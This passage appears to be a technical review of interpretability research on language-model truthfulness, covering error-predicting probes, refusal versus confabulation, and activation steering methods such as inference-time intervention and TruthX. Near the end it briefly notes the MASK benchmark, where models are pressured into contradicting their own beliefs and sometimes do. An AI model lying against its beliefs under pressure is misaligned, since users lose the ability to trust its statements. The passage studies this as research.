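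The test puts the other model at a disadvantage, because any sign of its own success leads to a wrong prediction on these questions. But such a sign would be private information about correctness, so the first model's advantage is still evidence that this information exists. The advantage is fairly small, and predictions on these questions were much less accurate overall than on the full sets.

A test's design can make detectors look better than they are. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports this problem in four of six widely used collections of hallucinations. In the affected collections, the model reads a prewritten answer instead of producing its own, and a detector may respond to that difference. The artefact raised AUROC by up to 0.43, and most detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for it. Two probes on upper-layer activations still reached 0.91 on one collection, but every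 method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a harder one.

### Refusing to answer

A model that lacks a fact can refuse to answer or make something up. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations predict which it will do. The test set has 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure facts, a probe could predict most errors by recognising recent events. Kazei read the activations just before the first word of each answer and compared the probes' predictions with predictions based on the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty.

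In Qwen3-1.7B, activations added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting whether an answer was correct. On obscure facts alone, the probe did slightly worse than the baseline. Activations helped more in distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei argues that this difference is expected because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its last activations must encode that outcome. But the model can write an answer without representing whether it is correct, which depends on the world.

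But the probe had mostly found the first word Qwen was about to write, so a refusal signal at this position isn't hidden knowledge either. When Kazei applied Qwen's unembedding matrix to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The output probabilities would probably show the same thing, but Kazei's baselines used only features of the prompt, so they didn't test this.

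Kazei also moved the activations along this direction. When Qwen was given questions it had got wrong, strong pushes towards refusal made it begin its answers with refusal wording, but only about 30% of those answers became real refusals. Forcing Qwen to begin with this wording had about the same effect. Strong pushes the other way turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, so Qwen would not have answered many of the refused questions correctly. This is unsurprising, because it had refused only questions about events after its training data ended.

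Activations helped predict whether an answer was correct much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for the Qwen3 models. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, they added 24.9 points of accuracy for Llama, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't seem to be the reason. Llama's probes also kept most of their advantage when Kazei moved them between three sets of questions. Kazei points to Llama's later training, in which Meta taught its models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This could encourage a model to represent whether it knows an answer. But Llama differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Llama's signal might also be visible in its output probabilities.

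*Not One Belief* describes work by Kumaran in which a model first answers a question and states its confidence, then decides whether to give the answer to a user. The stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. A probe that predicts when a model will withhold an answer may therefore be poor at detecting errors.

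### Answers that are readable but not written

Researchers can also look for the right answer inside the model, rather than for a sign that its answer is wrong. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the right answer is present in the middle layers when a model writes something else. They used 500 questions from PopQA and eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with one to eight billion parameters. The models answered 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

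Ruscio and Thompson test the first token of the correct answer. They call the answer "written" if that token has the highest logit of all tokens containing a letter or digit. They call it "readable" if the token's best score in the middle layers is higher than the best score of each of up to eight decoys. The decoys are the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would come from other people's birthplaces.

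Whether the model writes the answer depends on the selection margin:

M = z(answer) − z(strongest alternative)

Here z is a token's logit at the final layer, and the model writes the answer if M is positive. Suppose the final vector is (5, 3), the unembedding column for "Canberra" is (0, 1) and the column for "Sydney" is (0.8, 0.6). The logit of "Canberra" is 3 and that of "Sydney" is 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8, so M is −2.8 and the model writes "Sydney". "Canberra" might still have scored higher than "Vienna", "Ottawa" and the other decoys in an earlier layer.

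Ruscio and Thompson measured readability with three readers. The first was the logit lens. They also fitted a map much like the tuned lens and trained a probe to pick out correct tokens from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe on examples in which a randomly chosen candidate was marked as correct. The table gives the range across the eight models:

| Reader | Failures in which the correct token was readable |
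|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Fitted map | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All three readers at once, without the control | 9.8% to 16.0% |

With eight decoys, a random score would put the correct token first one time in nine (11%), close to the control's result. The trained probe exceeded the control by 14 to 21 percentage points, so the middle layers contain information about answers that the models fail to write. But the three readers often disagreed about which answers were readable, and all agreed on only about one failure in eight.

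Beating the decoys is also easy. If a model encodes only that a person is Polish, "Warsaw" may score higher than eight birthplaces from around the world. The correct token doesn't have to outscore the one the model produced either, so an answer can count as readable even if a wrong answer scores higher at every layer.

Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final vector to see how much support the correct token lacked. They measured support for a token by how far the vector extends along that token's unembedding column. For each failure, they raised the correct token's support to the median level in the model's successful answers. If that level is 12 in the example, the vector becomes (5, 12), and the logits are 12 for "Canberra" and 11.2 for "Sydney". The logit for "Sydney" also rises because its column points partly in the same direction as the column for "Canberra". If the level were only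 8, the logits would be 8 and 8.8, and the model would still write "Sydney".

This edit put the correct token first in 83% to 92% of failures, whereas random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. In a later test on five Qwen3 models, the edit's success rate ranged from 47% in the smallest to 85% in the largest. These results don't show that the models knew the answers, because the researchers had to know each answer to make the edit. Failures in which the answer was readable were also no easier to repair. When Ruscio and Thompson matched failures with readable and unreadable answers by margin, those with readable answers recovered less often in all eight models, although the difference was statistically clear in only five.

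Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit once, at the start of the answer, and then let the models continue. The first token was now correct in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. One reason is that the edit doesn't affect the vectors from which the model computes later tokens. Another is that many names start with the same token. If the correct answer is George Eliot, a model that has to start with "George" may continue with "Orwell". Some of the correct full answers may have been only one token long, in which case the edit supplied the whole answer.

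The best evidence that models have the knowledge needed for some questions they get wrong comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one prompt format but not in another. The researchers found 18 to 45 of these prompt pairs per model. They copied the activation at the last position from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of the failing prompts, while activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. The copied activation came from the model's own processing of the question, with no edit based on the correct token. However, the test only covers questions that the model already answers correctly in some format.

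### Which baseline decides

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared written answers, logits and activations on the same task. They gave models the premises of an argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained a single change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its written answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

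Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES" and found that the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. For example, if the difference is 5 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model writes "YES" both times because both values are positive, but a cut-off at 4.5 would separate them. Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

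| What the researchers used | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Difference between the two logits (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe on activations (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Comparing the probe with the written answers makes the smallest model seem to have a great deal of hidden knowledge, but the probe's advantage over the logits is 0.076 for that model and 0.008 for the largest.

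A baseline can also be too weak when models write longer answers. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

Whether a model's activations hold more information about which answers are correct than its output does therefore depends on what counts as output. They often do if only the written answer counts, because it leaves out the probabilities of all the other answers. If the probabilities, the full text and repeated samples count too, the probe should be compared with the best predictor that researchers can build from all of them, using the same labelled examples. Activations then usually add only a little. The large gap that Gekhman and colleagues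 found might also shrink in such a comparison, but it would probably not disappear, since Ashuach and colleagues found private information in factual recall, the same kind of task.

To show that a model has information about its own reliability, a probe must also predict the model's errors more accurately than question difficulty does, ideally with difficulty estimated from another model's activations. So far, the evidence that probes can do this is modest for factual questions and absent for maths. It also comes mostly from small models, and the largest that Villuri and colleagues tested had eight billion parameters. It is unknown whether the probe's advantage over the logits keeps shrinking in models hundreds of times that size.

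## Whether the truth signal affects what the model writes

A model could internally represent a statement as false without this affecting what it writes. Probes can't rule this out, because they only read activations. Researchers therefore change the activations along a truth direction while the model is running and check whether its answers change.

### Adding and removing a direction

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the language they are writing in, describes the usual test. Let h be an activation, μ the average activation and d a direction of length 1. Researchers can add the direction or remove it:

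add: h′ = h + αd

remove: h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

The number α sets how far adding the truth direction d moves the activation. Suppose d is (1, 0), μ is (1, 0), and a false statement has the activation (−2, 3). Adding the direction with α = 6 gives (4, 3), which a probe would classify as true. Removing it gives (1, 3), which is average on the truth direction and so no longer indicates whether the statement is true or false. Neither change affects the second number.

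Researchers add the truth signal to test whether it can change the output, and remove it to test whether the model depends on it. The signal's direction may come from a probe, from the difference between two averages or, as with the rabbit and the mouse, from an edited description. Researchers usually intervene in the middle layers, because an edit to the final vector can only change the next word.

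Any large push can disrupt a model, so the standard control is a push of the same size in a random direction. A random direction is almost perpendicular to d, so this push barely changes the truth signal. If only d changes the answers, the size of the push can't be the reason. But d may still carry something besides truth, so *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends two more controls: matched statements with reversed labels, and paraphrases that preserve the fact.

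### Inference-time intervention

The best-known early attempt to make a model more truthful this way came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They had noticed that probes on LLaMA-7B judged answers to TruthfulQA about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and store the output of every attention head at the last token.
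2. Train a linear probe on each head. The best was right 83.3% of the time, while many were no better than chance.
3. Select the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each selected head, compute the difference-of-means direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
5. As the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token. A typical value of α was 15.

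The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids false claims, so "I have no comment" is truthful. To discourage such replies, the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Li and colleagues tested each model on questions that they had not used to find its directions:

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
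| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 42.3% | 31.6% → 45.1% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Random directions left LLaMA-7B's main score at 31.2%, so the gain was specific to the chosen directions. The directions from the fitted probes raised the score only to 34.8%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result as the earliest sign that the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing behaviour.

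With 5% of the questions available, placing example questions and answers in the prompt brought LLaMA-7B to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. Combining the two gave 51.4%.

The multiple-choice scores rose much less than the free-answer scores. If the intervention made the model rely more on what is true, it should also help the model rank true answers above false ones. The difference suggests that part of the free-answer gain came from a change in how the model answers.

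### More caution or more truth

The main score can rise when a model declines to answer more often, even though it penalises uninformative answers. Suppose a model gives 100 informative answers, 30 of them true. If it replaces 20 of the false ones with "I have no comment", 50 answers count as truthful and 80 as informative. The score, which is the product of the two rates, rises from 30% to 40%, although the model answers no more questions correctly than before.

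This explains little of the gain for LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, whose share of informative answers fell by less than three points. It could explain more for Vicuna, whose share fell by about nine. It matters most in a later test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) reports that inference-time intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 37.0% to 41.7% but lowered the share of informative ones from 86.3% to 77.7%. The main score barely moved, from 31.9% to 32.4%, and the multiple-choice score stayed at 34.6%. In 187 of 817 cases the model gave an empty reply such as "I have no comment".

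In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the push that turned some wrong answers into refusals turned at most 10% of the wrong answers into correct ones. TruthfulQA would have counted those refusals as truthful. A push along the direction that predicted correctness changed few answers. Pushing either way had similar results and mostly affected the same borderline answers. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact that no general direction can supply. The experiments used one small model, so larger models might behave differently.

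Other work shows that steering can easily change style. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives examples in which steering also changed a text's formality, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest traits to produce. A direction built from TruthfulQA probably contains both truth and the cautious style of the dataset's true answers, and the model may respond mainly to the style.

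### Directions that training has to create

Zhang and colleagues' TruthX produces much larger gains than inference-time intervention. It uses an autoencoder with two encoders, one that turns each activation into a "truthful" code and one that turns it into a "semantic" code. Contrastive training pulls the truthful codes of true answers together and pushes them away from those of false answers. The semantic encoder learns to group activations by word instead.

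The editing direction δ runs from the average truthful code of false answers to that of true ones. To edit an activation, TruthX decodes it once with δ added to its truthful code and once with δ subtracted. The difference between the two results, scaled by a strength α, is added to the activation. TruthX does this in ten of the model's 64 attention and MLP modules. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main TruthfulQA score rose from 31.9% to 65.5%. The multiple-choice scores show how specific the direction is:

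| Edit | Multiple choice |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Towards "true" (δ) | 54.2% |
| Towards "false" (−δ) | 15.5% |
| Random direction in the truthful space | 35.0% |
| Random direction perpendicular to δ | 34.9% |
| Towards "true", without contrastive training | 34.6% |

These controls rule out the size of the edit as an explanation, but not a change in style. When asked what happens if you find a penny and pick it up, the unedited model wrote that you would have good luck for the rest of the day. The edited model wrote that you "will not receive any money or other benefit", and then that a penny is worth one cent. This answer rejects the superstition but is wrong about the money. With the edit reversed, the model wrote that you would get a trip to a magical land of pennies and rainbows. The direction could therefore track how sober or fanciful the writing is, as well as whether it is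 true.

Zhang and colleagues also applied both methods to other benchmarks without fitting new directions. One of these, FACTOR, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the factual continuation of a passage than to false ones.

| Benchmark | No edit | Inference-time intervention | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.9% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
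| FACTOR, news | 64.7% | 53.3% | 65.8% |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.8% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0% | 43.8% | 57.2% |

TruthX gains nearly 20 points on TruthfulQA, but only about five on Natural Questions and roughly one or less elsewhere. Inference-time intervention severely lowers scores on FACTOR, although Li and colleagues found small gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU with the older LLaMA-7B. Most of what these directions change seems to be specific to questions about misconceptions.

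TruthX had no effect without contrastive training, so the useful direction had to be created with labels. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations for truthful and false answers to TruthfulQA overlapped heavily when plotted. They trained a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, and added it at a middle layer so that the later layers would separate the two groups. Training used 32 labelled answers, plus 128 that the method had labelled itself. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.842, close to the 0.855 of a fully supervised version.

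Park and colleagues add this vector only after the model has finished its answer, so it gives no evidence about whether the model uses the truth signal while writing. But both methods suggest that truth is much less prominent in these answers than in plain statements about cities. An overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't mean that the information is missing, and Li and colleagues' best probe of a single attention head was right 83% of the time. Even so, if researchers have to strengthen a separation with labels before they can use it, a model's response to the strengthened signal is weak evidence that the model relies on the original signal.

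### "True" or "yes"

Effects on true/false questions are much larger. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's labels with a single direction, and Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for more. They asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They then trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions to meet three goals:

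- Adding a direction to a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing it from a true statement makes the model answer "No".
- Neither change has much effect on replies to unrelated instructions.

A set of such directions defines a cone, which contains every mixture of them with no negative weights. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often the model's answer switched:

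| Model | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

In Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.23 with the first direction in each cone and nearly 0 with the rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that several independent directions control judgements of truth.

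The experiment can't distinguish truth from agreement. Adding a direction always had to produce "Yes" and removing it "No", so a direction that makes the model agree would pass every test. The researchers also allowed only these two replies and did not compare their directions with random ones. When they lifted the restriction, some models answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions affect more than one English word, but this fits agreement as well as truth. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish them, because pushing a false statement towards truth should then produce "No", while pushing it towards agreement should still produce "Yes".

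### Whether a verdict carries forward

A truth signal could also matter indirectly, if the model uses the signal for one sentence to compute the signal for the next. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this with premises and conclusions in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one prompt, the premise "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" came before a proposed answer to a question about when New York's days are shortest.

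Premises strongly affected the probes' readings. A linear probe trained on Llama-2-7B without premises gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. This makes sense if the probe measures how likely a sentence is, given what came before. However, an unrelated premise moved the reading about 90% as far as a relevant one. Training the probe with premises reduced this to 58%. Both figures are averages of ratios, which can be inflated when the relevant premise has little effect, but irrelevant text clearly affected the readings.

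Schouten and colleagues then changed Llama-2-13B's activations instead of the text. At the end of each premise, they moved the activations in layers 8 to 14 towards "false", then measured the conclusion along the same direction. Conclusions that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and conclusions that contradicted it became more probable. If the model had just copied the altered signal forward, both kinds would have become less probable. The opposite effects suggest that the model combines the premise's truth signal with the logical relation between the sentences.

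This is some of the best evidence that a model uses a truth signal in its computation. But Schouten and colleagues measured the result with a probe, so their experiment doesn't show that the change affected what the model wrote. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examined the output and found that, although adding context changed the truth directions, steering along them still switched the written "True" or "False" in almost all cases, except in Qwen.

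### From verdicts to free writing

A model can use a truth signal when asked to judge whether a statement is true, but not use it when writing an ordinary answer. Ying and colleagues used factual questions, which are closer to ordinary writing because the model has to recall a name or a date. The small gain from their subject-specific directions depended on how strongly the model already favoured the right answer. In the tenth of questions where it favoured the right answer most strongly, the odds of that answer rose by about 10%. Where it favoured the wrong answer, the odds barely changed.

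The directions made wrong answers less likely and left the probability of the right answer unchanged. A slight increase in general confidence could produce much the same pattern. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.98 raises log-odds of 5 to 5.1 but leaves log-odds of 0 unchanged. So the directions may have increased the model's confidence without making it more truthful.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general truth direction did slight harm instead of helping because it may be a mixture of specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the output. But a mixture should still help a little, since it contains the useful directions. The data on agreeing with users is a more likely cause, because the direction specific to that data did even more harm than the general one.

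Two other experiments from 2026 found improvements on TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a 9.1-point difference between pushing the model strongly towards correct answers and pushing it equally strongly away from them, on 617 questions not used to find the direction. Random and perpendicular directions changed the result by less than a point, but the random controls can't show whether the effect comes from truth or from the benchmark's cautious style. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* reports better open-ended answers from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it had only 81 questions for both finding the direction and testing it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a newer version of TruthfulQA that offers just two answers to each question. A model can't improve its score there by declining to comment, though differences in style between the answers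 could still affect the score.

The largest effect outside TruthfulQA is on honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs. Three ways of steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. MASK compares answers with the model's own beliefs, so it separates honesty from knowledge, which TruthfulQA doesn't do. But the steering may have worked by making the model less likely to follow instructions to lie, without changing what it represented as true.

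None of these experiments tests whether a model relies on a truth signal when it hasn't been prompted to write falsehoods or judge whether statements are true. Researchers could test this by removing a truth direction while a model writes short biographies, then counting the false statements. They would also have to check that removing random directions, or directions for confidence or cautious style, doesn't cause the same errors.
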